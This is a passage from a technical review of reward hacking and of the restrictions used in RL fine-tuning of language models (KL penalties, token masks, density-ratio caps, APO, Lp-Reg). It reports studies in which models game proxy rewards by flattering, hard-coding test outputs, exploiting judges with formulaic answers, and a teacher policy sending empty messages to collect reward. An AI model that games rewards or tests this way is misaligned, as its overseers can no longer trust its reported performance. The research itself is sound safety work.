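d · (a − b · d),

which peaks at d = a/(2b). The constants a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, where the divergence is about 6 nats, and then confirmed it with a run up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For PPO, log d replaced the second d. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

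Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same for every penalty size, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments found the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports it for accuracy on GSM8K, where scoring the responses more pessimistically removed the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the peak depends on the number M of preference comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain in gold reward grew slowly, in line with √(log M), for both best-of-N and the KL optimum. The square root rises by 1.02 over that 500-fold range, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 0.79.

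Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that the true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward then reaches 0.41 at N = 3, falls to 0.16 at N = 15, climbs to 0.70 at N = 255 and falls again. A developer who relies on the theorem might stop increasing N at the first, lower peak. The result holds if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy reward rises.

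In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the highest-scoring ones. Even when it was wrong about only the top 5%, best-of-N got worse once N reached about 50. With N = 50, the selected response comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases. A softer rule did about 10% better. It picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the proxy reward, as in the KL optimum. To set how strongly the rule favors high proxy rewards, the developer needs gold rewards for a sample of responses.

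None of these experiments used a token mask, and a long response from the reference policy can easily contain a token with a probability below 0.0001. A mask might therefore have blocked some of the exploits. But the results show that a reward model's errors can outweigh its useful information even among responses sampled directly from the reference policy.

### Small changes over 200 tokens

A density-ratio cap of 2 on each token still allows the ratio for a whole 200-token response to reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, but a response with such a ratio isn't necessarily strange. Under this cap, a token can become certain only if its reference probability is at least 0.5, and a response made up entirely of such tokens is probably quite typical of the reference policy.

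Many small changes in the same direction are more of a problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reference policy uses a flattering word with probability 0.1 at each of 200 positions. Its responses contain 20 such words on average. If training doubles the probability at every position, the average rises to 40. The reference policy would write a response with 40 or more only about once in 60,000 attempts, although no token has become more than twice as likely. A mask at 0.0001 would allow the policy to go much further and use a flattering word at all 200 positions.

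The KL penalty does add up these changes. Doubling the probability at every position gives a divergence of 8.9 nats, which subtracts 0.89 from the reward at β = 0.1. That is still a small penalty if flattery greatly increases the reward model's score.

### Behaviour that becomes likely once it has started

The reference policy predicts each token from the text so far, including what the trained policy has already written. The flattery example leaves this out by treating the reference probability as the same at every position. Once the trained policy has started an odd pattern, the reference policy may assign high probability to the tokens that continue it.

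In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about what a policy can exploit within the support of an idealised reference policy that imitates trusted people. The reference policy gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how those people behave, and more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event can't favour the original over the variant, so a variant whose program is Δ bits longer keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

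A policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after the event with a total KL divergence of at most about Δ · log 2 nats. For Δ = 20 bits, this is about 14 nats. The bound holds however long the policy then continues, and even if the people it is supposed to resemble would never act that way. More training data does not remove the problem, because the event only has to be something the data do not contain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring.

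The theorem concerns the KL divergence, but a token-level mask has a similar weakness. A switch with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, could consist of five tokens, each with a probability of 1/16, and a mask with a cutoff of 0.0001 would allow all five.

An experiment also tested the idea on a real language model. The policy, trained from Mixtral-8x7B, played a teacher in a conversation, and the same base model played the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the policy when the student's replies were positive. The policy had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a KL penalty.

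With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages, and the student then did the same. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long series of them was a safe way to collect reward. The policy used most of its budget on the first few turns. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to empty messages, so continuing to send them used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy used this strategy less consistently.

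If a policy can follow a pattern every time with a divergence of only 10 nats from the base model, the base model must give that pattern a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even that proportion of real conversations, so the base model probably assigns too high a probability to this behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons. When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence stayed the same, empty turns were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

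The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence is a simple strategy only under this particular reward. Whether a token mask would have prevented the silence depends on how the initial surprisal was divided among tokens. A single token with a surprisal of 10 nats has a probability of about 0.00005, so a cutoff of 0.0001 would exclude it, but three tokens of 3.3 nats each would all pass.

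*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. Models played ten word games in a row, remembering the earlier ones, and could cheat by finding a hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover that they could cheat, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Habit is only one possible explanation, because a model that has found the solution knows where to look next time.

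As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true description of the trusted people is among those hypotheses, an action they would never take gets a probability of exactly zero, so any finite KL limit forbids it. In effect, this is a support constraint with a justification for its zeros. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the policy uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference policy for a large language model.

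### Thresholds on whole responses

A fixed probability cutoff for whole responses would take compounding into account, but it would exclude nearly all long responses. Averaging the negative log-probability over the tokens corrects for length. Suppose ordinary text averages 1 nat per token. A bad 10-token response that includes a one-in-a-million token then averages 2.3 nats per token, so a limit of 2 would exclude it.

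However, the policy can exploit averaging too, by adding ordinary tokens. Adding 90 of them lowers the average to 1.1, so the response passes. Averaging also misses repetitive behaviour such as the silent teacher's, because most of the tokens are very predictable.

A cap on the density ratio of the whole response avoids the length problem because both probabilities in the ratio shrink as the text gets longer. The system that generates the text could enforce the cap by tracking the ratio after each token. With a cap of 100, if the text so far is 20 times as likely under the fine-tuned policy as under the reference policy, the fine-tuned policy could make the next token at most 5 times as likely. Behaviour with a reference probability of one in 22,000 would then occur at most 0.5% of the time, even if the reference policy is likely to continue it once it has begun.

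Many different texts can also amount to the same exploit, so the behaviour can be fairly common even when each text is extremely unlikely. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* discusses how to estimate the probability of a hack that is too rare to appear in ordinary samples, which is difficult for this reason. Good answers can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of an exact text is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is unusual.

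### How likely were hacks before training?

If training mostly amplifies hacks that the starting model already produces occasionally, a support constraint will fail to block many of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, contained any of 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that such judges sometimes accept. In 300 training steps without a KL penalty, the model did not learn to exploit any of them.

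They then added these answers to the fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3% to 4% each and trained again. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit at least one kind. The first kind it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the starting model produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of these runs. In the main runs, a kind became common only if it earned a reward in at least about 0.75% of the model's responses at the start.

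A token mask based on the fine-tuned model would probably have allowed such exploits. Each token in a response is at least as likely as the whole response, so if the model gives a particular short answer to a prompt 1% of the time, every token in that answer has a probability of at least 1% in that context. A mask based on the model before this fine-tuning might have excluded some of these exploits.

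The unexploited rare answers are not evidence that rare hacks are safe in general. Each of these runs sampled only 76,800 responses, and the model typically earned several hundred rewards from an exploit before its frequency rose sharply. At the rare answers' original rate, earning that many rewards would probably have taken thousands of steps, which is possible in a large training run. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a hack was often the only response in its group to earn a reward.

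Coding experiments also show that the starting model matters. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat only after fine-tuning on data that included examples of cheating, but its rate then reached about 96%. Lyu and colleagues cite this work as finding that it is enough for about 1% of the fine-tuning data to be cheating examples. The fine-tuned model used only one method of cheating, which suggests that the examples determined which exploit it amplified.

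In 325 coding runs, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that models that cheated more often at the start did not always get to the point where half their responses were cheating any sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all mattered. In one setting, many early responses passed the visible tests because they were partly right, and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding eventually took over.

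The training runs already used weak versions of both approaches: top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and a KL penalty with a coefficient that was usually 0.001. Cheating still came to dominate many runs. With that coefficient, always using a hack that the starting model would use one time in a million gives a penalty of 0.014, while passing the tests earned a reward of 3. The top-p cutoff depended on the current policy, so these runs don't show whether a frozen mask would have prevented the cheating. But the first hacks that training reinforced must have passed the cutoff when the policy was still close to its starting point.

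The prompt affects these probabilities too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit coding tests unless they were prompted to look for exploits. A mask computed with such a prompt would allow exploits that the same cutoff might exclude under an ordinary prompt.

Correcting the reward may work better than restricting the policy when a model already uses an exploit often. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents with access to tools exploited flaws in their tasks 6.5% of the time. Changes such as separating the agents more strictly from the evaluation and limiting their access to files reduced this to 0.8%. The agents' success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

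## What does each approach cost in accuracy and diversity?

Restricting a policy has drawbacks even when the reward is correct. Truncation can remove a correct but unlikely token, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on good answers as well as on exploits. These drawbacks are easiest to measure in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and the reward is almost free of error. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

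Studies usually report two figures, Pass@1 and Pass@k. Pass@1 is the proportion of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so for a large k it measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k. For example, a model might solve one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, its Pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 50%, while its Pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

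### How far a pass rate can rise

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the original model solves a problem with probability q. The KL optimum multiplies the odds of success, q/(1 − q), by e^(1/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) restates this result in a study of image generators. A density-ratio cap of C on whole responses limits the pass rate to C · q. A support constraint has no such limit, as long as at least one correct response uses only permitted tokens.

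| Restriction | Highest pass rate, q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 5% | 36% | 86% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 96% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| Density-ratio cap of 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Density-ratio cap of 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Support constraint, correct response permitted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Support constraint, no correct response permitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

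Developers who use verifiable rewards usually choose a much smaller β. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value, which would let the odds of success rise by a factor of about 70 billion. In theory, the KL penalty should therefore barely reduce accuracy. It should not reduce Pass@k either, because the odds of success rise on every problem. The losses that researchers measure must come from training that stops far short of the theoretical optimum.

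### Correct tokens outside the top eight

To estimate what truncation would remove, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, used 1,000 problems with written solutions from the MATH dataset. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B each solution up to a certain point and checked whether the solution's next token was among the model's K most likely tokens. The last column below is the chance that every token in a 100-token solution is in the top K, if misses are independent.

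| K | Next token in the top K | 100-token solution entirely in the top K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 0.000002% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 16 | 98.5% | 21% |

The 8% figure greatly overstates the loss from a top-8 mask. Misses probably cluster in solutions with an unusual style or notation, which leaves more solutions with no misses. More importantly, the written solution is only one of many correct ones, so if its next word is the model's twentieth choice, the second choice may work equally well. The calculation is especially misleading for the first row. Almost no written solution consists entirely of the model's top choices, yet a model that always picks its top choice can solve many such problems in its own words. Wang and colleagues infer from the same row that collapsing onto the top choice would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths, but a model can miss a written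 token and still follow the same reasoning in different words.

These figures are also for ranks, not probabilities. Where many words are plausible, the ninth most likely token can have a probability of up to 11%. A top-8 mask would remove that token, but a probability cutoff of 0.0001 would keep it.

### Pulling back after wrong answers

Wang and colleagues' method, Anchored Policy Optimization (APO), changes how GRPO learns from wrong answers rather than using the top eight tokens as a mask. When GRPO penalises a token, it pushes up each alternative in proportion to its current probability, so an alternative with a probability of 80% gets a push 8,000 times as large as one with a probability of 0.01%. The unlikely alternative also loses probability whenever GRPO rewards another token, and eventually the policy stops sampling it.

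APO leaves the updates for correct answers unchanged. For a token y in a wrong answer, it replaces the probability ratio in GRPO's objective with

1.05 · π(y)/π_old(y) − 0.1 · π(S)/π_ref(S).

π_old is the policy that generated the answer. S contains the reference policy's eight most likely tokens, excluding y, and π(S) and π_ref(S) are their total probabilities under π and π_ref. Because the advantage is negative, training makes this expression smaller, which lowers the probability of y and raises that of S. Leaving y out of S prevents the second term from raising the probability of y while the first term lowers it.

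The paper's subtitle calls the method "support-constrained", but APO forbids nothing. A token outside the top eight can still become common if it leads to correct answers. APO only encourages the policy to keep probability on the set as a whole. Wang and colleagues derive that the pull on the logit of a token k in S is proportional to

π(k) · (1 − π(S)).

They argue that this lets the policy recover suppressed alternatives. However, the formula implies that a token whose probability is close to zero gets almost no pull, which is the same weakness they identify in GRPO. The pull also disappears when S has nearly all the probability, even if most of it is on a single token.

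### APO compared with a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues trained three models for 240 steps and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average percentages. For Pass@K, each model had 256 attempts at each problem in the three smaller sets and 16 in the two larger ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@1 | Pass@K | Qwen2.5-7B, Pass@1 | Pass@K | Llama-3.2-3B, Pass@1 | Pass@K |
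|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 77.0 | 22.4 | 71.9 | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 76.6 | 42.7 | 70.6 | 25.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.5 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 72.9 | 22.0 | 47.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on errors only | 46.8 | 75.0 | – | – | – | – |
| APO | 50.7 | 78.1 | 43.6 | 73.4 | 25.5 | 47.1 |

The KL penalty lowered Pass@1 by three to five points on every model. Applying it only to wrong answers recovered about half of the drop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between two gradients, since the penalty pulls the policy back towards its original uncertainty even when the policy is becoming confident in a correct answer. The penalty's gradient also remains active after clipping has removed the reward's gradient.

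On the two general models, the KL penalty preserved more coverage than plain GRPO and almost as much as APO. APO's main advantage there was that it preserved coverage without losing accuracy. APO still lost some diversity on Llama, where its Pass@K was eight points below the original model's.

The Pass@K differences on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are too small to support much of a conclusion. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each, so one AIME problem changes the five-set average by 0.67 points. Most of APO's 1.5-point lead over GRPO comes from one AIME problem and one problem from another small set. The KL penalty scores below GRPO entirely because of three problems on AIME 2025.

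The size of S had a modest effect. With 4, 8 and 16 tokens, Pass@1 was 49.5, 50.7 and 50.1, and Pass@K was 76.1, 78.1 and 77.4. With no pull, they were 48.9 and 76.3. Wang and colleagues think the larger set adds noise from unlikely tokens, but differences of about a point could also be chance. They compared these settings on the same five benchmarks used for the main results but list only one KL coefficient, 0.01, so a better-tuned penalty might have lowered the scores less.

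All these results are for mathematics with verifiable rewards, so they don't measure resistance to a faulty reward model. APO's design also gives little reason to expect such resistance. The pull acts only on responses that score below average, but an overrated response scores above average, so training would reinforce it with no pull.

### Training without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because policies tend to hack reward models. Its argument for removing the penalty therefore doesn't extend to a learned reward.

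*DAPO* raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 to 50%, versus 30% with plain GRPO. It removed the KL penalty, but its step-by-step breakdown of the gain lists five other changes and does not isolate the effect of this removal. One of the five loosens PPO-style clipping. Under the usual 20% limit, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which added two points. Other projects, including *UloRL* (2025), have followed *DAPO* in dropping the KL penalty.

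Direct comparisons of training with and without the penalty give mixed results. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a penalty coefficient of 0.001 left Pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced Pass@128. On two of Wang and colleagues' models, the penalty lowered Pass@1 and raised Pass@K. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work reporting that carefully designed KL objectives improve both reasoning and stability.

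The penalty seems more useful as a stabiliser when the reward does not check correctness. *UpSkill* (2026) rewarded models for producing distinguishable kinds of response. Its R1 model often collapsed without a KL penalty, and a coefficient of 1 prevented this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used rewards based on the model's own certainty. A KL coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and final accuracy hardly improved.

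### Unlikely tokens that sustain exploration

Some unlikely tokens are valuable because they start a new line of reasoning. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" reasoning sparks. They found that models trained with GRPO gradually stopped sampling these words at low probabilities, and that performance levelled off and then collapsed. Rewarding randomness in general sped up the collapse, because it also promoted irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

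Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg) uses truncation to decide which unlikely tokens to protect. It applies min-p to the policy's distribution, removing tokens with less than 0.02 times the probability of the most likely token, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the most likely token has a probability of 80%, the cutoff is 1.6%, so "wait" at 3% stays and "cost" at 0.5% is removed. Lp-Reg then penalises the forward KL divergence from this filtered distribution to the policy. The penalty applies only when a sampled token passes the filter, has a negative advantage and is among the least likely tokens in the batch (roughly the bottom 1%).

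The penalty for dropping a token depends on the direction of the divergence. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, a policy that drops a token with a reference probability of 3% has a divergence of only 0.03 nats at that position. The forward divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for a protected token approaches zero.

On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model also trained stably for 3,000 steps. These results suggest that a model can keep exploring without its least likely tokens if the cutoff is low enough to keep the useful ones. But Huang and colleagues found only that useful words were more likely than noise on average, so any cutoff will misclassify some. Their cutoff also changes with the policy, so the filter stops protecting "wait" once that word falls below 2% of the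 top token's probability.

### Can training exceed the base model's reach?

A support constraint would do little harm if reinforcement learning only made the base model's existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues argue that current training does only this. In their comparisons, trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. During one training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

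They also found that the base model assigned high average probability to the trained model's reasoning. This test covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, and a long response can have a high average probability even if it contains a few very unlikely tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence that a token mask would have permitted all those responses.

The main counterexample is ProRL, a method for much longer training that keeps a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference policy. *The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, reports that ProRL's developers argue that the pattern appears only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found some support for this on three families of puzzles, where ProRL stayed ahead of its base model at the largest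 number of attempts tested. But overall, the ProRL model that gained 48 questions lost 175 that its base model could solve. On AIME 2024, an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while the base model solved 93.3%.

Yang (2026) questions the statistics behind many of these comparisons in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Among nine public models tested with the usual limits on response length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, in which the trained model led at first and later fell behind. That result was narrow and did not survive correction for multiple tests. Length limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

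Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives each model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The evidence supported a loss only for the two smaller models. In separate runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four versions of GRPO, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

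Yang traces the losses to 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after ProRL training the model solved one 105 times and the other never. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective would have given both problems the same pass rate, so it cannot explain the difference. A support constraint probably wouldn't prevent these losses, since the repeated answer was often the base model's most common mistake.

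None of these studies measured how many correct solutions a token mask would remove. Yue et al. and Yang both sampled with top-p = 0.95, so every success they counted used only tokens that this truncation allowed. Even a solution that the base model almost never finds may contain only permitted tokens.

In such a case, the main obstacle is that training may never sample the solution. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* examined this in 910 runs with small models under thirteen training recipes. In every recipe, the number of sampled groups that contained a success predicted learning better than the number of problems and attempts did. This also held with a KL coefficient of 1, far above the usual values.
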